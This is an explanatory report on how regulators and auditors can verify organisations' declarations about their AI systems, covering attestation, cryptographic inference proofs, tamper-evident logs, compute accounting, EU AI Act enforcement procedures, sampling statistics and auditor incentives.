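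Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on a machine with eight recent NVIDIA chips. Protection reduced the amount of text the models could process by about 1% to 3% when the operator configured everything well, but by 30% to 40% with some standard configurations. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured only speed, not whether the protection could withstand an attack.

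The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that someone could extract secrets from the protected area by opening the machine and adding a device to its memory. Guarded data centres make this harder, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recommends judging a machine's surroundings separately from its attestation. The signed report doesn't help with that because it does not tie the machine to a particular cloud provider, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out. An auditor who reads only the report can't tell whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or on the lender's own premises, where the lender has access to it and possibly a motive to interfere.

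Attestation can also correctly identify software that is unsafe. *Is private inference real yet?*, a May 2026 check of commercial services, found one whose attested software let the operator log in remotely. The signature was genuine, so only someone who read the software could find the problem.

Companies already sell services with attestation, but its use in regulation is less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates that use as still needing research and development. The closest parallel to the lender's case is in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to decisions about grant applications. One of its conditions is an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints. A lender that updates its model every month would need someone to check and list each new version, or the auditor would have no current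 fingerprint to compare it with.

### Mathematical proof of an output

An auditor can use a cryptographic proof to check that an output came from a particular model without trusting the chip or seeing the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold for the committed weights, the input and the output. If the operator used another model, it has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

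The auditor can check the proof in seconds, but the operator needs far longer to make it. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) needed 47.8 seconds to prove that a model with 7 billion parameters had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. Proofs for this model took roughly 250 to 340 times as long as the calculation itself.

That covers reading a prompt once, but a model repeats a similar calculation for every token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) quotes an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. Newer systems avoid much of this by proving the whole answer at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 86 tokens a minute for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At that rate,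 a 400-token loan assessment would take nearly five minutes to prove.

In August 2026 the start-up Attestable said it had made such proofs practical, and reported 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. The day after the launch, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* noted that the company had not published how long a proof takes or named its proof system, and that outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks. The method is still some way from routine use for large models. A lender's scoring model may be much smaller, so proofs for it may take less computation.

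An auditor could require proofs for only a random sample of outputs, chosen after the lender has committed to all of them. If the lender had used a different model for 5% of its cases, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those cases more than 99% of the time. At the slowdown Xia and colleagues measured, proving 100 out of 10,000 outputs would roughly quadruple the lender's computing, whereas proving them all would multiply it by about 300.

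Weaker proofs take far less time to produce. With the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only a random part of them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of the same model. Xia and colleagues report a much shorter time for the same full-proof system, so such figures depend heavily on the set-up. The lightweight method assumes that different models produce distinguishable intermediate values, and this assumption is less certain than the cryptography behind a full proof. *TOPLOC* also records intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone with a copy of the model can check this record faster than the model generated the answer. In the researchers' tests, these checks detected every change of model, prompt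 or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Even a full proof has gaps. Current systems convert the model's numbers to simpler ones first, so the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one the lender tested. The proof also doesn't show that the lender's input was correct, so it would still be valid if somebody entered the wrong income for an applicant. And it can't rule out that the staff use a second model's scores instead.

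### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The auditor needs records to connect the model's output to a real applicant. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the lender can edit it before an inspection. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the stored hash changes the next entry's own hash, so hiding the edit requires rewriting every later entry.

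The lender could still rewrite the whole chain, so it needs to send the latest hash to the regulator or another outsider regularly, perhaps every evening. The outsider can then detect any change to the earlier entries. The hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the applicants.

This costs very little, and any organisation with a competent IT department could do it now. But the chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If an entry records that an employee reviewed an application on Tuesday, the chain proves only that the lender had made that entry by Tuesday evening. Nor does a log identify the model. As noze points out, a log of requests to a rented model shows that a request took place, but not which weights produced the response. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, leaves this kind of logging off until the customer turns it on, so some organisations won't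 have even that record.

The auditor therefore has to compare the log with real decisions. Checking recorded entries mostly exposes wrong entries, not missing ones, as in the audits of US federal inventories. To find applications that the lender never logged, the auditor should start from evidence outside the log, such as loans paid out, rejection letters or applicants' complaints, and look for the matching entries. If 5% of decisions were missing from the log, a random sample of 60 decisions would include at least one of the missing ones about 95% of the time. Applicants can also confirm what income they declared, which the cryptographic proof could not do.

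### Checking declared computing power

One way to look for a second, undeclared model is to account for all the computing an operator does. Most of the work on this concerns international agreements about very large AI projects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the problem that states may agree to limits only if they can tell whether others are complying.

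According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that an operator's declared uses of AI chips are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. The paper considers projects that use thousands of chips for months.

In a known data centre, an overseer can compare the operator's declared work with the chip-hours available. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared work adds up to only 600,000, the operator has to explain the other 120,000. Power meters can help to show whether the chips were idle or broken during those hours. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) goes further by measuring the electric current that a single chip draws. Its recordings include cases in which the operator hid training inside work it had declared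 as answering users' requests.

Inspectors could also monitor the data centre's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which the inspector records a hash and the time of everything that enters or leaves. The operator must later show that its declared work matches that traffic. The inspector doesn't have to read the data. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing companies or states to reveal their secrets.

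Most of these methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators could get around the ones that rely on chips, network taps and sensors until research advances substantially. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance much sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, and that governments could use the same approaches on domestic companies.

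However, accounting for computing power is little help in checking the lender. If its model needs two seconds on one chip per application, scoring 500 applications a day takes less than 17 minutes. A second scoring model of the same size would use too little computing to stand out from the lender's other work, and it could run on a laptop.

### What the lender can prove

The table shows how far each method would go toward verifying the lender's five claims, assuming the lender cooperates and the auditor applies the method properly.

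| Claim | Model-identity test | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof | Log checked against real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs the named model | Probably | Yes, if the fingerprint includes the weights | Yes, for the outputs proved | No |
| It runs the documented version | Sometimes | Yes, if the fingerprint includes the weights | Yes, for the outputs proved | No |
| The model receives only the stated inputs | No | Partly, by identifying the software that prepares them | Only that this input gave this output | Mostly |
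| The output only sorts applications | No | Partly, if the sorting software is included | No | Partly |
| Staff decide | No | No | No | Partly |

Attestation and a good log together would cover most of the technical claims. The claim that the output "only sorts" applications is harder to verify, because their order can decide some of them. For example, the lender's staff might work from the top of the list and stop when they have lent the month's budget, so that applications lower down are rejected unread. The auditor can detect this by counting the rejected applications that no employee opened.

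For the applications that staff did open, the auditor can begin with the override rate, the share of cases in which staff decided against the model's recommendation. (If the model only ranks applicants, the auditor can instead count loans to people near the bottom and refusals to people near the top.) If staff handle 10,000 applications a month and go against the model in 100 of them, the override rate is 1%. A rate this low could mean either that staff check carelessly or that the model is accurate.

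A small experiment can distinguish between these explanations. The lender gives its staff 100 randomly chosen applications without showing them the model's order. If they disagree with the model about one or two, the low override rate probably reflects real agreement. If they disagree about 12, they would evidently decide many cases differently on their own, and seeing the model's order changes their minds. That result would show that the model has more influence than the lender declared, though not whose judgement is better.

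Time per case is a useful second check, especially when the auditor calculates it from a source other than the lender's log, such as payroll records. These are harder to fake than a log, which an employee can inflate by leaving a file open during lunch. If the lender has two loan officers who each work 140 hours a month, they can spend an average of at most 1.7 minutes on each of the 10,000 applications, even if they do nothing else. An average can mislead, since a sensible officer might spend 20 seconds on an obvious case and half an hour on a difficult one. But if the lender claims that staff read a 12-page file every time, 1.7 minutes is not enough.

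Neither figure shows why staff behave as they do, so the auditor also has to interview them. Officers may need a manager's permission to override the model, or lose part of a bonus if a loan they approved against its advice goes bad. They may not know they are allowed to disagree. The auditor should speak to them without their managers, choose several past decisions and ask how they reached each one. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well interviews would work, because people can lie. But to mislead the auditor here, several officers would have to invent the same story about files they did not choose.

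Honest lenders can fail these checks. A manager may believe that staff make the decisions, because the written procedure requires it, and learn only from the override experiment that staff no longer do. Training and more time per case would then help more than a penalty.

If the lender passes every check, the regulator has the technical and practical facts, but the risk category still depends on a legal judgement about the use. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, in agreements between states, inspectors may prove that a project stayed within a technical limit without establishing whether the limit makes anyone safer.

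The EU lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, whether or not a person makes the final decision. If the lender's model sorts applicants by how likely they are to repay, the lender could prove all five claims and still have a high-risk system. If the model only separates complete applications from incomplete ones, it may qualify for an exception. A US federal agency using the repayment model for a loan programme would instead have to ask whether the output was a principal basis for its decisions, and the override rates and interviews could determine the answer.

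## Audits, inspections and penalties for false declarations

Authorities don't have the staff to check every declaration as closely as the lender's. They have to choose which ones to check, and what they learn depends on how they choose, who does the checking and what an organisation stands to lose if its declaration is wrong.

### The EU procedure for a doubtful exemption

Article 80 of the AI Act deals with systems that have a listed high-risk use but that the provider has exempted under Article 6(3). Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act sets out the procedure:

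1. A market surveillance authority needs "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk. It may run checks to look for such reasons, using the entries in the EU database.
2. It evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. If the system is also in use in other member states, it informs them and the Commission.
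4. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and restrict, withdraw or recall the system. A restriction counts as justified unless another authority or the Commission objects within three months.

Suppose the software firm registered its CV-ranking program as a CV organiser. An official who saw the firm promising recruiters "your ten best candidates" on its website would probably have sufficient reason to open a case. The evaluation could be short, since ranking applicants fits none of the exceptions.

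Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine even if it corrects everything by the deadline, while a provider that made an honest mistake faces one only if it misses the deadline. An authority therefore has to prove motive only if it wants to fine a provider that met the deadline.

The authority also sets the deadline. Under Article 79, which covers AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, a provider gets at most 15 working days. A small firm without a quality management system could not build one in that time and would have to stop selling the program.

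The procedure in Article 80 has a gap because the article mentions only systems exempted under Article 6(3), and not products whose providers decided that they were not on the high-risk list at all. The European Commission's online summary, *Article 80*, describes the procedure as applying to systems "initially deemed non-high-risk", which could include those products. To act on them, an authority may have to rely on Article 79 or on Article 83, which lets it order a provider to register a high-risk system or produce missing technical documents.

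### Seeing the documents and the code

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation for a high-risk system and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as their work requires. They can ask for remote access.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the documents and data, or found them insufficient.

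These powers are awkward to use in a dispute about classification, because they apply to high-risk systems and the provider denies that its system is one. A provider could argue that the authority must prove the system is high-risk before demanding the evidence needed to prove it. That argument would probably fail, because the EU's general market surveillance law also covers AI systems and lets authorities demand documents and inspect premises, and because a provider that exempts itself must hand over its assessment on request.

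The limits on access to source code matter less than they seem to. The code might show that the program calculates a score for each applicant, but not what the firm tells customers to do with the score. Under the general law, officials can also buy products under a cover identity, and they may learn more about a program's purpose from the sales presentation than from the code.

When a system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the national authority may be unable to get the information it needs about that model. It can then ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises the system too. A national authority that suspects a violation can then refer the case to the AI Office, which must answer within four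 months.

The cheapest way for an authority to check a provider's self-classification is to write to the provider with questions. The Act's fine for misleading information applies to replies to an authority's request. The Act doesn't seem to include a similar EU-wide fine for providers that exempt themselves and make a false register entry, although member states can set penalties for any infringement. If an official writes to ask whether a product scores or ranks applicants, the provider has to answer and can be fined if the answer is false. A letter may also prompt an honest provider to recheck its classification, as the audit letters in Denmark may have done with careless taxpayers.

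### How many inspectors there are

The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, fundamental rights and safety. Many countries were slow even to name the authorities, which they had to do by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) counted eight out of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, though the list may have been out of date. By September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had found 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The arrangements in Bulgaria and Iceland were still undefined.

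Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), became the country's surveillance authority and complaints office on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. According to estimates in the implementing bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, the specialist work would need 33.2 posts, plus 9.8 for support. The industry association Bitkom puts the number of additional staff at just over 60, perhaps because it counts more authorities. It thinks these staff can manage only if they use AI extensively.

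Germany's 16 states also share the work. KI Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), an AI industry group's comment on the draft law, doubts that all of the states' data protection authorities can supply the staff. It also warns that a company selling software to schools nationwide might have to negotiate with 16 authorities. The company could then get different answers about the same product, even if every authority were careful.

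No authority can yet have completed an Article 80 case about hiring software, because the classification rules for listed uses apply only from December 2027. The first cases concern other parts of the Act. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections, which dealt with prohibited uses of AI (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Spain's AI agency has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026).

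Another Spanish regulator, the data protection authority (AEPD), has already warned a company that was considering a tool much like the CV-ranking program, one that would use AI to screen and evaluate CVs (*La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). Data protection law already applies to such tools whatever their category under the AI Act, so an authority can act on a tool before anyone has settled its classification.

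The Commission has moved faster on frontier models, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which Euronews called the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

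But a company answers a request for information with another statement of its own. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that makes this point. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about, for example, their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on self-declarations.

### How many entries to check

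With a random sample, a small authority can learn a lot about a large register. Suppose a share r of the entries is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is correct is 1 − r, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, the authority needs to reduce that second figure to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

The table rounds the result up to a whole number. The staff time is based on two invented figures: three working days per check and 200 working days per official per year.

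| Share of entries that are wrong | Checks needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 months |
| 5% | 59 | 11 months |
| 1% | 299 | 4.5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 45 years |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the register, as long as the register is much larger than the sample. An authority needs 59 checks whether the register has 5,000 entries or 50,000. If it had 200 entries, ten of them wrong, 51 checks would be enough.

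An authority that checks 59 entries and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. But in a register of 10,000 entries, several hundred could still be wrong. Finding one error is also weak evidence of how common errors are. If three of the 59 are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every wrong entry, which is optimistic given how often experts disagree. If they catch only 70% of wrong entries, each check has a 3.5% chance of finding an error when the error rate is 5%, and the authority needs 85 checks instead of 59. The authority could roughly estimate the catch rate by having two inspectors check some of the same files, as the IRS did in its trial.

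An authority could check every entry in the register, find them all correct and still know nothing about undeclared systems. California's technology department had this problem when it questioned only the agencies that had declared something.

### Estimating what is missing

To estimate how many AI systems are undeclared, an authority needs a second list of systems compiled without using declarations. It can then check what share of that list was declared, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing some fish, making a second catch, and checking what share of it is marked.

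Suppose a register contains 60 high-risk hiring systems. Investigators search contracts, job adverts and vendors' customer lists and find 50 such systems, of which 20, or 40%, are in the register. If the register also contains 40% of all high-risk hiring systems, there are 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 in total.

The two lists together name 90 different systems, which leaves about 60 of the estimated 150 on neither list. Those 60 are the most useful part of the estimate, because nobody has found them. The estimate is rough because the lists share only 20 systems. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 110 to 185.

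A more serious problem is that the systems most likely to be registered also tend to be the easiest for investigators to find. A large employer with a well-known vendor probably has a compliance department that registers the system, and investigators can also find the system through contracts and press releases. The register and the investigators' list therefore overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the register look more complete than it is and the estimated total number of systems too low.

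The next table is an invented example with 220 systems. The two lists have the same totals as before, so an authority that ignored the difference between the groups would still estimate 150.

| Systems | True number | In the register | Found by the search | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Obscure | 180 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| All | 220 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

Estimating each group separately gives the right answers here, 40 and 180. An authority could try this by splitting the lists by employer size or vendor, but it can't be sure it has found every difference that matters.

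The estimate can also be too high. If officials miss five matches because the register calls a program "TalentSort" and the contract uses the vendor's name, the real overlap is 25 and the total is 120. Systems on the search list that turn out not to be high-risk also inflate the estimate. Someone therefore has to check the matches and classifications before publishing a figure, but only for the 50 systems the search found.

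### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An authority with few inspectors may want private auditors to do the checking. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested how such auditors behave under different rules. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

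The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. A randomly chosen group of about half the plants changed to a new system:

- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random part of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

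Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Pollution also fell, mainly at the plants that had polluted most.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. But the researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

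An employer in New York chooses and pays the auditor who tests its hiring tool for bias, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The amended AI Act takes that choice away from the provider only when the AI Office is responsible for a system that needs an outside assessment before sale. The Commission then assigns the assessment to an independent body, but the provider still pays that body directly. An assessor has less reason to please a provider that can't choose it, but the new Gujarat rules went further by also fixing the fee and requiring some of the work to be repeated.

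Repeating the work is harder for AI classifications because two competent lawyers may disagree about a category, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get almost the same number. An authority could begin with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a program produces a score for each applicant. New York's state auditors found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one, so a second review can be worthwhile even when both reviewers are public officials.

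### Reports from employees and applicants

Employees often know what outsiders can't see, such as an instruction to interview only the 20 highest-scoring applicants. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In one study, American employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in health care, where those who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. But the industries differ in other ways too, and the study covers only discovered frauds.

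Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Those rules prohibit retaliation but don't offer a reward. They may reassure an employee of the supermarket chain more than a developer at the small vendor, which could easily guess which of its three developers had talked. Whistleblowers also can't help much with honest mistakes, because an employee who shares the company's misunderstanding won't see anything to report.

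Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a competitor or a trade union, can complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls individuals' complaints an essential contribution to enforcement.

Evidence from older fields of regulation suggests that an authority should not rely on complaints to measure how common violations are. In *Why Complain?*, Weil and Pyles (2005) compared complaints about unpaid overtime in the United States with estimates of how many workers employers had underpaid. They found roughly one complaint for every 130 violations, and industries with many violations did not necessarily produce many complaints. Complaints may be an even weaker measure of undeclared AI use, because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, whereas those workers could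 check their payslips.

The AI Act tries to solve that problem by requiring deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people about the system, and by giving people a right to an explanation of its role in a decision that seriously affects them. But both protections apply only to high-risk systems, so applicants lose them if the software firm passes its program off as a filing tool. Trade unions, competitors and journalists may be better placed to notice the false label, because they can compare the firm's advertising with the register.

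### Letting organisations correct themselves

An organisation that finds a mistake in its own entry should have a good reason to report it. The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried such an incentive on a large scale. Under its audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and promptly fixes it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules, which removes the advantage of waiting.

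*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to use the policy to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Toffel and Short (2011) later found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their environmental performance. Because facilities chose whether to disclose, part of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that comes forward. The earlier result suggests that leniency supplements inspections and would do little in a country where companies don't expect to be inspected.

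Leniency for cartels is a better-known model but a less useful one. Cartel members race to confess because only the first gets full immunity. A provider that has misclassified its own product has no such reason to hurry, unless a customer also knows what the product does and could be fined too.

A sensible rule for AI registers might waive the fine for any provider that raises its own risk classification before an authority contacts it, but still require the provider to comply by an agreed date. The publication of the final EU guidelines would be a good time to introduce this rule, because many honest providers will probably learn from them that they chose the wrong category. The AI Office already has a related power for the systems it supervises. It can close a case if a company makes binding commitments, and reopen it if the company breaks them or gave misleading information.

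### Is heavier checking worth it?

Opponents of heavier checking have good reasons. Each check takes up the organisation's time, and in a small firm the only person available to handle it may be the developer who writes the product. Few people understand both machine learning and employment law, and those an authority hires cannot help companies comply. The European Union acknowledged in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that compliance was already more burdensome than expected. Inspectors can also misjudge a borderline product, and a start-up may not survive until a court corrects the mistake.

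Random checks partly address this objection, because most organisations are never checked. A provider that has claimed an exception should already have its assessment on file, so it would only need to send that document in the first stage of a check. Officials can investigate further if the assessment doesn't match the provider's advertising.

Workplace safety offers good evidence that random inspections can work without seriously harming the businesses inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the study found no harm to jobs, sales or business survival. Checking software classifications differs from checking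 workplace safety, but the finding weakens the claim that inspections must damage small businesses.

Random selection also wastes effort when inspectors already know which firms are likely to break the rules. In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and the same colleagues (2018) had the regulator inspect randomly chosen plants more often, and average pollution hardly changed. They estimated that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. Those officials had years of experience with local factories. An AI authority in its first year knows much less about its providers, so it may do best to choose a large share of its inspections at random at first, then target more of them as it learns which entries tend to be wrong.

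Another option is to presume that a system is high-risk until someone shows otherwise. The EU and the US federal government both do something like this for listed uses, but they let the organisation decide for itself whether it has rebutted the presumption. A stronger version would base the presumption on a feature that outsiders can observe. For example, any product sold to employers that scores or ranks applicants could count as high-risk unless the provider convinced the authority that it wasn't. The authority would no longer have to argue about what "preparatory" means, and a firm that lacked evidence would lose the dispute instead of winning it. The presumption would also cover some harmless products, and their makers would have to prove that they were harmless. A firm that never declared its product would be unaffected until someone found the product.

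The most demanding option is to have an official confirm each exemption before the system goes on sale. This would catch honest errors before they affected anybody and stop firms from profiting from a false classification until they were caught. But if 1,000 providers claimed exemptions in a year and each file took three days, the work would require 15 full-time officials, nearly half of the specialist posts in the German estimate. With five officials, the backlog would grow by about 670 files a year. Bitkom similarly fears that the bodies that assess high-risk products could become a bottleneck.

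Prior confirmation by an official makes most sense where there are few systems and the harm is hard to undo, such as software that helps decide who loses a welfare benefit or which suspects the police investigate. It suits hiring software less well because there are many products and vendors update them often. A program that an official approved in March may have a new "best match" button by June.
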